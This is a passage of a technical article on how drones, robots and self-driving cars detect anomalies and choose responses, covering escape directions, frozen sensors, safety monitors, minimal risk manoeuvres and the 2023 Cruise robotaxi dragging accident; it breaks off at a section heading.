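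A robot can escape from between two obstacles by treating that case separately. *Autonomous Mobile Robot Navigation* (Vokhidov, 2024) describes a wheeled robot with eight ultrasonic range sensors that turns away from an obstacle on its left or right. If it detects obstacles on both sides, it backs up and turns at random. Turning away from an obstacle is close to the opposite-direction rule, but this robot compares each distance with a fixed limit instead of using an anomaly score.

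### Checking the path

A sensor can give a normal reading even when there is no room to move in the direction it faces. Suppose a drone inspects a building while flying 1 metre to the left of its wall. The right-hand sensor normally reads 1 metre, so this reading has an anomaly score of zero. If a bird approaches from the left, both the simple rule and the weighted sum send the drone into the wall.

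The autopilot therefore has to check the actual distance along the escape path. A drone that moves at speed *v*, reacts after a delay *t* and brakes at a rate *a* needs a clear distance of

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a* + *r*,

where *r* is the distance from the sensor to the outer edge of the drone on that side. At 2 metres a second, with a delay of 0.3 seconds, braking at 3 m/s² and an *r* of 0.3 metres, this comes to about 1.6 metres. The wall is too close, so the drone has to escape in another direction, such as backwards, or move more slowly.

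Four narrow beams also leave most directions unchecked. If each sensor covers 25 degrees, together they cover 100 of the 360 degrees around the drone. The weighted sum can send the drone in a direction that no sensor covers. For example, if the danger scores in front and on the left are equal, the escape direction is diagonally back and to the right, midway between two beams. The drone can first turn 45 degrees clockwise so that its right-hand sensor checks the path.

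### A frozen sensor drives the drone backwards

If the front sensor freezes at 2.0 metres, its z-score stays at −4 wherever the drone goes, so the simple rule keeps moving the drone backwards. At half a metre a second, it travels 30 metres in a minute. If there is a wall behind the drone, the weighted sum stops it 2.0 metres from the wall, where the back sensor's z-score is also −4, but in open air the drone keeps going under either rule.

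The drone can test the sensor with a short movement. If it moves 0.5 metres back from a stationary obstacle, the front reading should rise by 0.5 metres. Suppose each range reading has a noise of 3 centimetres and the drone measures its own movement to within 5 centimetres. The expected and measured changes should then agree with a standard deviation of

√(0.03² + 0.03² + 0.05²) = 0.066 metres.

A frozen sensor misses the expected change by 0.5 metres, or 7.6 standard deviations.

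A person walking towards the drone at the same speed would also keep the reading at 2.0 metres. Turning on the spot can distinguish a real obstacle from a faulty sensor, and it requires no clear path. After a quarter turn clockwise, the left-hand sensor faces the original forward direction. If it reads about 2 metres or less, something is there. If it reads 4 metres while the front sensor still reads 2.0, the front sensor is probably faulty. A person could leave the beam during the turn, so the drone should repeat the test before ignoring the front sensor.

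A sensor frozen at 4.0 metres is dangerous because its anomaly score is zero, so it never triggers the rule, and its reading makes the path in that direction look clear. The autopilot can catch this fault before it needs an escape path by checking throughout the flight whether the readings change as expected when the drone moves.

### Avoidance with three range sensors

None of the studies discussed here tests the opposite-direction rule itself, so they give no success rate for it. Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar ran a similar test on a Crazyflie, a palm-sized drone, with range sensors facing front, left and right. To imitate a fixed-wing aircraft, the drone flew at a constant speed and could only steer, so it could not back away from an obstacle in front.

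A small neural network set the drone's turning speed. It had learned by trial and error in simulation, with rewards for reaching a target and penalties for collisions. Its main input was a map of the 2 × 2 metre area around the drone. Each range reading added a smooth hill to the map at the obstacle's position, and the target appeared as a valley. The software shifted the map as the drone moved and multiplied every value by 0.95 at each step, so old obstacles faded.

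The drone could also weave from side to side when the network's output did not call for a turn, which swept the three beams over a wider area. The table shows how often each version reached the target without a collision in the most crowded simulations. The small area had four fixed and four moving obstacles, and the large one had 16 of each.

| Method | 5 × 5 m area | 20 × 20 m area |
|---|---|---|
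| Network without map or weaving | 79% | 62% |
| Network with weaving only | 81% | 62% |
| Network with map only | 88% | 79% |
| Network with map and weaving | 94% | 83% |
| Model predictive control | 90% | 71% |

Model predictive control repeatedly calculates the best path from a model of the drone and the obstacles the drone can detect. Of the five, the network without a map is the closest to the simple rule, since it used only the current and previous readings and the target's direction and distance. Adding the map raised its success rate by 17 percentage points in the large area. In a moderately crowded version of that area, making the map fade faster, by a factor of 0.1 per step, lowered the success rate from 90% to 77%.

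These results suggest that memory matters more than the exact rule for turning away. An obstacle that leaves a narrow beam is still there, but a rule that uses only current readings no longer accounts for it. The benefit of weaving is less certain. In the large area, weaving added four points with the map and none without the map, and a second comparison in the same setting gave success rates of 80% without weaving and 86% with it.

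Ranjbar Divkoti and Aguiar also report 12 real flights in an area of 1.63 × 2 metres. The drone reached its target in 11 of them. In the other flight, which did not use weaving, it hit an obstacle that was in the gap between the sensor's beam and the outer edge of the propellers, although the abstract reports no collisions. The researchers assumed that no moving obstacle would approach from behind, where the drone had no sensor, but that assumption is unsafe for a drone that backs away from danger.

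### Moving along a contact force

A collision gives a drone a more direct indication of which way to move, because the obstacle pushes it away. The autopilot can estimate this push from the sensors and motors it already has. An accelerometer measures specific force **f**, the acceleration without the contribution of gravity. If *m* is the drone's mass and **T** the thrust of its propellers, any remaining force is

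**F** = *m***f** − **T**.

Suppose a 1-kilogram drone hovers with 9.8 newtons of thrust and drifts forward into a wall. The accelerometer reads 9.8 m/s² upwards, as expected from the thrust, and an unexpected 5 m/s² backwards. The wall is therefore pushing the drone backwards with 5 newtons, and the drone can get away from the wall by moving in that direction.

*External wrench estimation, collision detection, and reflex reaction for flying robots* (Tomić, Ott and Haddadin, 2017) uses an estimate of this kind to detect collisions and trigger a safe reaction. A *wrench* is a force together with a torque. The torque helps locate the contact, since a 5-newton force that produces a torque of 1 newton-metre must act along a line 0.2 metres from the drone's centre of mass. Tomić's earlier *A Unified Framework for External Wrench Estimation, Interaction Control and Collision Reflexes* combines the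 wrench with a geometric model of the drone to find the point of contact and the direction perpendicular to the surface. *Full-body collision detection and reaction with omnidirectional mobile platforms* (Kim, Llado and Sentis, 2016) applies the same idea to a wheeled robot, using torque sensors in its drivetrain.

The estimated force meets several of the rule's conditions by itself. It comes from the surroundings, it indicates contact, and its direction follows from physics rather than from which sensor scores highest. However, another obstacle may lie in the direction of the force, and the method reacts only after the drone has touched something.

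Wind also pushes on a drone, so a headwind can be mistaken for contact with a wall. Tomić (2018) distinguishes the two by estimating the wind and the contact force at the same time. One version estimates the wind speed from the external force, predicts the torque that wind should produce, and detects a contact when the measured torque differs from the prediction. After a contact, it assumes the wind changes very slowly, so it can attribute the sudden change in force to the obstacle.

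At higher speeds, the drone may be unable to retreat even when it has identified the right direction. Hermeler and colleagues flew a soft-framed drone into a wall at about 5 metres a second. The impact reversed its velocity within tens of milliseconds, and the gate in PX4's Kalman filter then rejected correct velocity measurements because they were too far from the prediction. As a result, the autopilot's velocity estimate was close to zero while the drone was drifting backwards.

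The recovery software REFLEX first steadies the drone with a small neural network that uses only the accelerometer, the gyroscope and the estimated direction of gravity. After 0.3 seconds, it resets the position and velocity estimates, and it returns control to the autopilot once the drone is steady and its estimated velocity agrees with new measurements. The drone recovered from 19 of 22 impacts with REFLEX and from 1 of 14 with the standard autopilot.

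These experiments show that a drone can retreat after a hard impact, but the drone did not choose the direction. The researchers set the retreat point, and an external motion-capture system detected the collision. Hermeler and colleagues also describe an earlier drone with contact sensors at the corners of a protective shell. It used the contacts to predict its motion after the impact, moved away, and adjusted its path to avoid hitting the obstacle again. Its fastest reported recovery was at 3.7 metres a second.

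### Scoring the ground ahead

A vehicle can also give an anomaly score to each place it might go, then plan a route through the places with low scores. This avoids the assumption that the safest direction is opposite the most anomalous one.

*Safe Robot Navigation via Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection* (Wellhausen, Ranftl and Hutter, 2020) presents such a method for a four-legged robot. Operators walked the robot through a park, a forest and farmland for about two and a half hours. Software recorded where the robot's feet landed and cut out the matching patches from its camera and depth images. This produced 10,000 examples of ground that had supported the robot, with no manual labelling.

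The detector compresses each image patch into a list of features and learns the probability distribution of these features on safe ground. In a new image, it marks areas with improbable features, uses depth measurements to locate those areas in three dimensions, and adds them to a grid that a route planner can use. It can flag a pond or a fire even if neither appeared in the training data.

With colour, depth and surface slope as inputs, the best detector rated a random safe patch as more normal than a random unsafe one about 95% of the time. The same type of detector scored only 64% with colour alone, because a concrete wall and a road can have the same texture. People labelled the unsafe patches for this test.

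A detector that ranks most patches correctly can still block many safe routes. One version using colour and depth accepted only 43% of safe patches at a threshold that let through 5% of unsafe ones. Adding examples from new weather and lighting conditions improved it. The detector also flagged tall vegetation and bright reflections, which were missing from its training data. Wellhausen and colleagues evaluated image patches rather than complete journeys, so they did not measure how often a robot following the map would choose a safe route.

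### Predicting failure along a planned path

Even where the ground is safe, a robot's planned path can lead to trouble, for example by taking it out of its crop row. *Proactive Anomaly Detection for Robot Navigation with Multi-Sensor Fusion* (Ji, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2022) presents a detector called PAAD that considers the planned path as well as the surroundings. PAAD runs on a small wheeled robot that drives between rows of corn.

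PAAD receives a camera image, a lidar scan and an image of the planned path from the camera's viewpoint. From these, a neural network predicts the probability of failure at ten points along the path, the furthest 1.8 metres ahead. The network learned from examples of failure, unlike a detector trained only on normal data. Each time a person had to take over and reposition the robot, this added labelled examples to the recording.

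The researchers replayed recordings from 1.3 kilometres of driving at normal speed and counted how many failures each detector caught. The lidar rule raised an alarm if objects within 0.3 metres blocked 85% of the view ahead. NMFNet is another neural network that combines camera and lidar data, but it uses planned steering and speed commands instead of a picture of the path.

| Detector | Ordinary field: failures caught | Ordinary field: false alarms | Weedy field: failures caught | Weedy field: false alarms |
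|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar distance rule | 2 of 3 | 10 | 2 of 8 | more than 40 |
| NMFNet | 3 of 3 | 7 | 6 of 8 | 19 |
| PAAD | 3 of 3 | 1 | 7 of 8 | 8 |

The detection rates are rough because there were only 11 failures, but the difference in false alarms is large. Hanging leaves often block a sensor without blocking the robot. A drone that moved away from every short distance reading would have the same problem with false alarms among branches.

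Another experiment shows that PAAD could help compare directions, although it doesn't choose one itself. Ji and colleagues gave the detectors the same camera image with different possible paths. PAAD predicted failure for some paths and not others, while three networks that used planned commands gave almost the same prediction for all of them. A planner can use a detector to pick the safest path only if the detector distinguishes between paths. Ji and colleagues cite two earlier systems, LaND and BADGR, that choose a robot's actions by predicting the outcome of each, although in more open surroundings.

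### Moving towards familiar states

A vehicle can also use the anomaly score to choose a direction without singling out a sensor. The score's *gradient* describes how the score changes with small movements, so the vehicle can move in the direction that lowers it fastest. If the score is based on an estimate of how common each state was in the training data, lowering it means moving towards more common states.

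Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Manifold*, tested this on a robot arm that had learned to pick up a small bin and drop it into a larger one. Its controller copied 120 demonstrations by a person and became unreliable when the arm strayed from the positions in them. The recovery method has three steps:

1. A neural network converts the camera image into a point **z** in three dimensions. Training makes a movement of the gripper change **z** by the same amount in the same direction.
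2. A second network estimates *ρ*(**z**), the density of demonstrated positions around that point, given where the bin was at the start.
3. The arm combines its usual action with a movement along the gradient of *ρ*. The lower the density, the more weight the recovery movement receives.

The first step makes the gradient usable as a command, because a gradient calculated directly on the image would only show which pixels to change.

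| Test | Success without recovery | Success with recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up and drop the bin | 25% | 55% |
| Same task, training actions recorded one step late | 0% | 50% |
| Same task, after a push in a random direction | 10% | 70% |
| Push the bin to the target | 20% | 25% |

The gain after a push is the best evidence that following the gradient can return a robot to positions where its controller works. In the first test, the rates correspond to 5 and 11 successes in 20 attempts. The small gain in the pushing task shows that returning to familiar positions helps little if the controller usually fails there.

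The gradient of a density can also become too weak to guide the robot when its readings are furthest from normal. For a Gaussian distribution, the slope at six standard deviations from the mean is about 6.6 million times smaller than at one. Using the logarithm of the density avoids this, because its slope grows in proportion to the distance from the mean.

Following the gradient returns a drone to familiar states, which are not necessarily safe. If a delivery drone usually cruises at 30 metres and a gust lifts it to 45, following the gradient brings it back down to 30 metres, even if a new crane is in the way. A record of normal flights can also include habitual near misses, such as a route that always passes too close to a power line. In the four-sensor example, following the gradient would move the drone away from the open door until the readings were close to 4.0 metres again.

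Whether familiar conditions are safe depends on how engineers collect the data. Every foothold in Wellhausen and colleagues' training data had supported the robot, and Reichlin and colleagues used demonstrations of a person doing the task. But the data only describe conditions when they were collected. Reichlin and colleagues describe no check for obstacles on the way back, so a drone using their method would need a separate obstacle check.

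### Why the lowest score now can be the wrong goal

Sometimes a vehicle has to pass through an unusual state to reach a safe one. If the drone with four range sensors flies through a doorway 1 metre wide, the left and right sensors each read about 0.5 metres, 7 standard deviations below normal. The sum of their squared z-scores rises from near zero to 98. A drone that always moves to lower its current score would not go through, even if the doorway were the only way out of a burning room.

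*GUARD* (Gupta, Wu and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem in software for robot hands by predicting what follows each action. The method rewards the hand for completing its task and penalises it at every step for being in an unfamiliar state. It learns to estimate the total of future rewards and penalties for each possible action, giving less weight to later ones, and adjusts the hand's movements to raise that total. Gupta and colleagues argue that simply minimising the current anomaly would give no warning of where an action will lead.

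The experiments compared GUARD with several alternatives on four simulated tasks, including hammering a nail and opening a door. The disturbed tests added random errors to the hand's movements.

| Method | Average success, normal | Average success, disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Original controller | 60% | 41% |
| Estimate of future task rewards only | 66% | 50% |
| Lower the current anomaly score | 72% | 52% |
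| GUARD | 96% | 80% |

Lowering the current score was still better than leaving the controller alone. GUARD did much better, but its training also included task rewards and practice, while the method that lowered the current score learned only from the original demonstrations. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of GUARD's advantage came from looking ahead.

Looking ahead also fails if the predictions were learned in conditions too different from those the robot faces. On a real robot hand, GUARD raised the success rate from 20% to 60% for rotating a screwdriver, and from 70% to 95% for turning it upright with the palm facing down. With the palm facing up, success fell from 30% to 10%. Gupta and colleagues had trained the method entirely in simulation, where the screwdriver rarely twisted in the hand the way it did on the real robot. They think GUARD could not anticipate this movement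 and therefore did not correct it.

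## Deciding whether and how to react

An alarm is not enough to decide whether the vehicle should react, because that depends on how dangerous the situation is, which an anomaly score does not measure. Even moving in a direction that looks safe, such as the one opposite the most anomalous sensor, can be riskier than carrying on.

### Unfamiliar does not mean dangerous

A situation can be familiar or unfamiliar, and it can be safe or dangerous. All four combinations occur:

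| | Safe | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar readings** | Cruising on the usual route in light wind | A normal descent, with a person standing in a gap between the range sensors |
| **Unfamiliar readings** | The first flight with a heavier but permitted payload | A broken propeller |

An anomaly detector separates unusual sensor readings from normal ones, but the vehicle needs to separate dangerous situations from safe ones. A heavier payload causes a false alarm because it changes the readings without creating danger. The detector also raises no alarm when a person is below the drone, because the person's presence doesn't affect the readings.

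*Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta et al., 2025) demonstrates the unfamiliar but safe case on a standard control problem. A small neural network pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. A run is safe if the pole stays within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre for 20 steps. After training, the researchers changed the gravity and the pole's length and mass, then measured how probable the resulting motion was under the training data. For many settings this probability dropped sharply while the pole stayed well within its limits. The network performed well when the mass changed, but worse under stronger gravity and with certain pole lengths.

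### Predicting a violation instead

Lin, Dutta and colleagues conclude that a monitor should predict whether the vehicle is about to break a safety rule. Their monitor works in four steps:

1. **Predict the path.** A neural network uses the vehicle's last five states (position, speed and heading) to predict the next five.
2. **Calculate the margin.** If the car must stay 0.3 metres from every wall and the closest predicted distance is 0.5 metres, the margin is 0.2 metres.
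3. **Allow for prediction errors.** The monitor records by how much its recent predictions overestimated the margin, and takes a high quantile of these errors as its allowance.
4. **Compare.** If the margin is smaller than the allowance, the monitor raises an alarm. An allowance of 0.25 metres would trigger one here.

The third step is a variant of conformal calibration that keeps adjusting its quantile. When an error exceeds the allowance, the quantile rises by 0.45 percentage points; otherwise it falls by 0.05. Nine decreases cancel one increase, so over a long period the allowance is too small about 10% of the time, even if conditions change. This rate is an average, so the allowance could be large enough on every straight but too small at many of the corners.

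The researchers tested the monitor on two simulated cars. One was a model racing car that used 21 lidar beams to steer through a corridor 1.5 metres wide. The researchers disturbed it by removing five beams or adding errors of up to 1 metre to its measurements. The other car drove on a two-lane track. It had trained with one other car but met up to five in the test. Each cell below gives the percentage of violations the monitor predicted, then the percentage of its alarms that were correct.

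| Method | Five beams missing | Noisy lidar | Up to five other cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction without an allowance | 48 / 100 | 79 / 97 | 82 / 71 |
| Earlier method that assumes limited change | 45 / 87 | 63 / 87 | 77 / 71 |
| Adaptive allowance | 56 / 92 | 96 / 61 | 97 / 54 |
| Adaptive allowance, after retraining | 94 / 76 | 98 / 79 | 98 / 59 |

The last row's alarms came on average 4.8 to 4.9 steps before the violation, out of a possible five. That version had retrained its path predictor on earlier runs in which the predictions were poor. A car that loses five beams for the first time has no such runs, so the third row, where the monitor missed 44% of violations, is a better guide to how it would perform. The tests show that predicting violations can work in unfamiliar conditions, but they did not include an ordinary OOD detector, so they don't show how many false alarms this approach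 would avoid.

### A prediction depends on the readings too

The main objection is that a path predictor also relies on sensor readings, which may be wrong. Lin, Dutta and colleagues assume that their monitor knows the map, the car's state and every obstacle without error. They assume this to keep safety monitoring separate from state estimation and object detection. In the corridor test, the missing beams misled the network that steered the car, while the monitor still received the car's true position.

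A real vehicle has no such privileged source. Suppose a drone must stay above 10 metres and is sinking at 1 metre a second, but its altimeter has frozen at 40 metres. A predictor that uses the altimeter forecasts a height of 40 metres and a margin of 30. After half a minute the drone breaks the limit, and the predicted margin is still 30 metres. The adaptive allowance doesn't help, because the monitor checks its forecasts against the same altimeter and records an error of zero.

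The two methods therefore serve different purposes, and a vehicle needs both. Comparing the altimeter with GPS reveals that the altimeter is frozen, but not whether the drone is in danger. The autopilot can then predict the path from each altitude. If both predicted paths are safe, it has time to find the faulty sensor. If either leads to a violation within seconds, the autopilot should react before it knows which altitude is right.

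### Monitoring conditions, inputs and model errors

A vehicle that relies on a neural network has a third thing to check. Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, separate three monitors and tested them on software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

- The first checks *operating conditions*. It compares the aircraft's position and attitude with the limits of a normal approach.
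- The second looks for *unfamiliar inputs*. It compares each image's brightness, saturation, amount of edges and entropy (a measure of how varied the pixels are) with the training images.
- The third looks for signs of *model errors*. It compares values inside the network with those that accompanied correct detections in training.

The network made an error on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic images. The table shows how well each monitor caught these errors. The last column gives the share of all images that the network processed correctly but the monitor rejected.

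| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors caught | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 20.5% | 23% | 15.9% |
| Unfamiliar inputs | 19.1% | 20% | 15.0% |
| Model errors | 10.6% | 20% | 6.6% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48% | 31.1% |

A monitor that rejected 20% of images at random would catch about 20% of the errors. The first two monitors hardly improve on that, which supports the argument that unfamiliarity is a poor measure of danger. The third catches errors at nearly twice the random rate. All three together catch about half the errors but reject two images in five.

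The ranking reversed when Dario and colleagues corrupted the images. With medium random noise, the network failed on 60% of images. The monitor for unfamiliar inputs rejected every image, while the monitor for model errors caught only 6% of the failures. The monitor for operating conditions could not help because the corruption left the recorded position and attitude unchanged. In the densest fog, the monitor for unfamiliar inputs rejected 95% of the images, although the network handled 71% correctly. That monitor also missed most errors under medium "frosted" blur, so even a severe disturbance can leave the four image properties looking ordinary.

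### How often erratic flight becomes unsafe

Khatiri, Mohammadi Amin and colleagues (2025), in *When Uncertainty Leads to Unsafety*, also measured the difference between unusual and dangerous behaviour, using simulated PX4 drones. The drones avoided obstacles using a camera, and a search program arranged the obstacles to make this difficult. Three of the researchers labelled each flight by looking at plots of it. They labelled a flight unsafe if the drone came within 1 metre of an obstacle, or within 3 metres on a path with a high risk of collision. They labelled it uncertain if the drone moved erratically, for example by turning back and forth in front of a gap.

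| | Erratic, then unsafe | Erratic but safe | Steady but unsafe | Steady and safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set (189 flights) | 16 | 16 | 9 | 148 |
| Second set (542 flights) | 123 | 43 | 15 | 361 |

In the first set, 50% of the erratic flights became unsafe, compared with 6% of the steady ones. In the second set, the figures were 74% and 4%. Erratic flight is therefore a strong warning sign, but 36% of the unsafe flights in the first set and 11% in the second were steady. The same people judged both steadiness and safety from the same plots, which may have made the link look stronger. These percentages would not apply to ordinary flights, which have far fewer close obstacles.

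The researchers then trained an autoencoder on five-second windows of the headings that the avoidance software requested. It recognised erratic flights with a precision of 90% and 96% in the two sets. When it was used to predict unsafe flights, its precision was 43% and 74%, and it caught 52% and 87% of them. No detector of erratic flight could do much better, because so many erratic flights end safely.

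In the first set, the first warning came on average 50 seconds before the drone got within 1 metre of an obstacle, and in the second set, 42 seconds before. These lead times are long because the drone often hesitated near the obstacles before flying between them. They leave time for a mild response, such as hovering while a person looks at the camera image.

### Weighing an alarm against a response

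Whether an alarm justifies a response depends on the costs. Let *p* be the probability that ignoring the alarm leads to a crash, *L* the cost of the crash, *e* the share of such crashes that the response prevents, and *C* the cost of the response. The response is worthwhile if

*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*.

Suppose a crash costs 10,000 euros and an unplanned landing costs 500 but always prevents the crash. Landing is worthwhile if *p* is above 5%. If a one-minute hover costs 5 euros and prevents half the crashes, hovering is worthwhile if *p* is above 0.1%. In the delivery fleet described earlier, 3.7% of flagged flights had a fault. Even if every fault led to a crash, the drone should hover rather than land.

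A single anomaly score can therefore have several thresholds, with a low one for cheap responses and a high one for expensive ones.

### Five responses and what they require

Each response depends on some part of the vehicle still working, and the fault behind the alarm may have disabled that part.

| Response | What must still work |
|---|---|
| Drop the sensor | Isolation of the right sensor, and another source for the same quantity |
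| Slow down | Speed measurement, control, and enough lift or a gap in traffic |
| Hover or stop | Position or velocity measurement, motors or brakes, and a place to wait |
| Return or land | For a return: navigation, a clear route and enough battery. For a landing: height measurement and clear ground |
| Hand over to a person | The radio link, trustworthy data, and time for the person to understand them |

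**Dropping the sensor** is the least disruptive response, and the vehicle can often continue its mission if the system has isolated the right sensor. The vehicle then has less redundancy, so the autopilot should tighten its other limits, for example by keeping a drone further from the ground.

**Slowing down** gives the software more time and shortens the braking distance. With a delay of 0.3 seconds and braking at 3 m/s², a drone needs 19.7 metres to stop from 10 m/s but only 5.7 metres from 5 m/s, about 70% less. A fixed-wing aircraft must stay above its stall speed, below which its wings can't produce enough lift to hold it up.

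**Hover or stop.** A multirotor can hover while the software runs further tests, such as turning on the spot to tell an obstacle from a frozen range sensor. To stay in place, it needs GPS, a camera or another measurement of its movement, because position errors from an IMU alone grow too quickly. Hovering is the wrong response to a failing motor because it uses up the time left to land.

**Return or land.** If a drone's fault is getting worse, landing is usually better than flying back because it takes less time, provided the ground below is clear. Flying back 2 kilometres at 15 metres a second takes more than two minutes, while descending from 40 metres at 1 metre a second takes 40 seconds. A drone with a faulty altimeter needs a second height measurement to land, since it has to slow its descent just above the ground.

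The system can **hand over to a person**, who can interpret situations that no designer planned for, but this response has more requirements than any other. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, list what a remote operator of a car needs: reliable live data on the vehicle and its surroundings, a stable and protected radio connection, a short delay, and enough time. The operator may also be watching several vehicles, and may have had nothing to do for hours. A drone cruising at 15 metres a second covers 150 metres in the ten seconds an operator might take to understand the situation, so it should hover before requesting help.

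A vehicle can also start with a mild response and move to a stronger one if the anomaly persists. This does not work for sudden faults. For example, a drone whose engine has stopped has to go straight to an emergency landing.

### A robot arm that pauses, nudges and restarts

Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, tested such an escalation on a robot arm that reaches for a door handle. The detector converts each camera image into a list of features and measures its distance to the nearest image from normal runs. If the distance exceeds a threshold, the arm pauses for four to five seconds. If the anomaly persists, the arm moves about 2 centimetres, which changes the camera's view slightly. As a last resort, it returns to a starting position similar to ones that led to success before.

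The researchers disturbed 20 trials with each version, for example by covering the handle with a hand. The arm never reached the handle without detection and recovery, but it succeeded in 15 trials (75%) with them.

| Response | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 48 | 3 |
| Small movement | 45 | 3 |
| Restart | 42 | 9 |

The 48 pauses in 20 trials include many false alarms. Some occurred because the arm's own movement blurred the image until it no longer resembled the normal ones. In a separate test, about 26% of the images the detector flagged were normal. Most of the five failed trials failed because the detector missed an anomaly and the arm hit the handle.

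The gain was much smaller on a second task, putting an object in a bowl. A general-purpose control network succeeded in 48% of 25 disturbed trials without recovery and 60% with it, a difference of three trials that could be chance. The network succeeded in only 56% of trials without disturbance, and recovery cannot fix a controller that often fails in normal conditions.

False alarms matter little for this arm because it can stand still for five seconds without danger. The same pause also matters little for a multirotor near its landing site. A fixed-wing aircraft has no equivalent way to pause, and a car on a motorway should not stop like this.

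### An emergency brake on a small robot

When an obstacle is close, a vehicle has no time to respond gradually. *Embedded Out-of-Distribution Detection on an Autonomous Robot Platform* (Yuhas, Feng and colleagues, 2021) describes an emergency brake for a Duckiebot, a small wheeled robot from the open-source teaching platform Duckietown. A variational autoencoder on the robot's Raspberry Pi scored camera images, and any score above the threshold set the wheel speeds to zero. In a test, the robot drove towards an obstacle 70 centimetres away.

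The robot stopped in time in 35 of 40 runs, at a median distance of 14.5 centimetres. In every run, the detector scored at least one image taken before the robot reached the obstacle above the threshold, but in the other five runs the score was ready only after the impact. The detector typically took about half a second per image, but before the collisions it took between 0.6 and 1.3 seconds, probably because the operating system did not guarantee it processor time.

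Yuhas and colleagues calculated that a lower threshold would stop the robot earlier and prevent some collisions, but would also stop it when no obstacle was near. Their threshold was already low, at the 80th percentile of normal scores, so it flags about 20% of normal images. If the scores were independent, a robot processing two images a second would brake unnecessarily about every 2.5 seconds on an empty track. They did not measure how often this happens, because every run had an obstacle.

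The researchers also defined an image as out-of-distribution if something blocked the lane, so unfamiliar and dangerous meant the same thing in this test. That suits an emergency brake but is rarely true on a road, where a harmless shadow or a new road marking would also be unfamiliar.

### The minimal risk condition

In rules for self-driving cars, the *minimal risk condition* is the end point of an emergency response. The standard SAE J3016 defines it as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The *minimal risk manoeuvre* is the movement that brings the vehicle to this condition.

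A minimal risk condition has the lowest risk available, which can still be high. In *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) distinguish this condition from a *safe state*, in which the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. They argue that a vehicle that stops without analysing its surroundings is not performing a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to stop in a good place.

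Where the vehicle stops matters most on fast roads. Kröger and Brettin consider the hard shoulder of a motorway to be usually the least risky place to stop, and a traffic lane to be usually unsafe. If a fault has stopped the car in a lane, the remote operator may have to choose between leaving it there and moving a damaged car that could swerve into faster traffic or lose its connection halfway.

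Braking hard in response to an alarm can cause a rear-end crash. Suppose a car travels at 14 metres a second (about 50 km/h) with another car 14 metres behind, and an alarm makes it brake at 8 m/s². The driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds, having travelled 21 metres, then also brakes at 8 m/s² and hits the stationary car at about 38 km/h. If the first car brakes at 3 m/s² instead and the driver behind still brakes at 8 m/s², the gap shrinks by only 5.4 metres and there is no collision. But the first car's stopping distance grows from 12 to 33 metres, which makes it more likely to hit something in front of it.

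Brettin, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving*, simulated this problem for remotely driven cars that brake as soon as they lose their connection. They used about 186,000 starting situations based on recordings of real traffic on a straight urban road. Every strategy that immediately began substantial braking to a standstill led to high collision rates. The simulation shows that such crashes are plausible, but it does not estimate how often they would happen. The result also applies to a car that brakes because of an anomaly score, since the driver behind cannot see the reason for braking in either case.

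The last response, calling a person, can leave a car with no way to reach a minimal risk condition. Brettin, Salem and colleagues describe an automated car that reaches roadworks outside its design domain and calls a remote operator to drive it through. If the connection fails there, the operator can't steer and the automated system is in conditions it was not built for. The researchers propose allowing remote driving only where a dedicated system on the car can still carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre.

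A stopped vehicle can also endanger people who are not near it. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, collected such incidents from news reports and public records:

- About ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in San Francisco's North Beach district in 2023 and blocked its narrow streets.
- Several robotaxis pulled over during severe weather in Austin in 2024, as their safety software intended, and partly blocked traffic, including a ramp.
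- In 2026 a robotaxi reportedly stopped near the scene of a fatal shooting in Austin and obstructed an ambulance crew.

The collection contains only cases that went wrong, so it doesn't show how often that happens. But it shows why a company might program its cars to leave the lane after stopping. European rules restrict this by allowing a fully automated car to leave a minimal risk condition only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause has gone.

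### The Cruise accident of October 2023

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, stopped, then moved again with the pedestrian underneath. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024) reconstructs the sequence using the investigators' published report. The pedestrian had entered a crosswalk on the far side of a junction after the traffic light turned green for the cars. A human-driven Nissan hit the pedestrian first. The robotaxi began braking just before it hit the pedestrian and was still moving at close to full speed on impact. Its front wheel ran over them, and it stopped quickly.

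The robotaxi's software had to classify the collision to choose its next action. It registered a side impact, but the car had hit the pedestrian with its front and run over them. Cruise had programmed the car to pull out of the traffic lane after a side impact to reach a minimal risk condition. According to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), the car began this manoeuvre about 0.05 seconds after stopping. It reached 7.7 miles an hour (12 km/h) and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet (6 metres).

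The pedestrian's body then obstructed the car and the wheels slipped. The software treated this second anomaly as a failure and slowed the car to a halt. It did not connect the slip with a person under the car, although one of the side cameras showed part of the pedestrian's legs throughout.

The investigators' report gives no reason for the pull-over rule beyond reaching a minimal risk condition. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* suggests that public criticism of robotaxis blocking traffic may have influenced the rule. The rule made the car's next movement depend on a single classification, with no check of the space under the car. If the car had stayed still after every collision until a person examined the scene, it would have blocked the lane, but the wrong classification would not have made it move.

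## Failures on aircraft, drones and road vehicles

The Cruise robotaxi detected its collision but misclassified it. In other cases the error came earlier, in the sensor readings or in the check that compared them. The most detailed examples come from airliners, because their flight recorders store the output of individual sensors. The checks on the aircraft described here were fixed rules written by engineers, not learned models of normal flight. A learned detector that compares the same sensors could make the same mistakes.

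### Two frozen sensors at Perpignan

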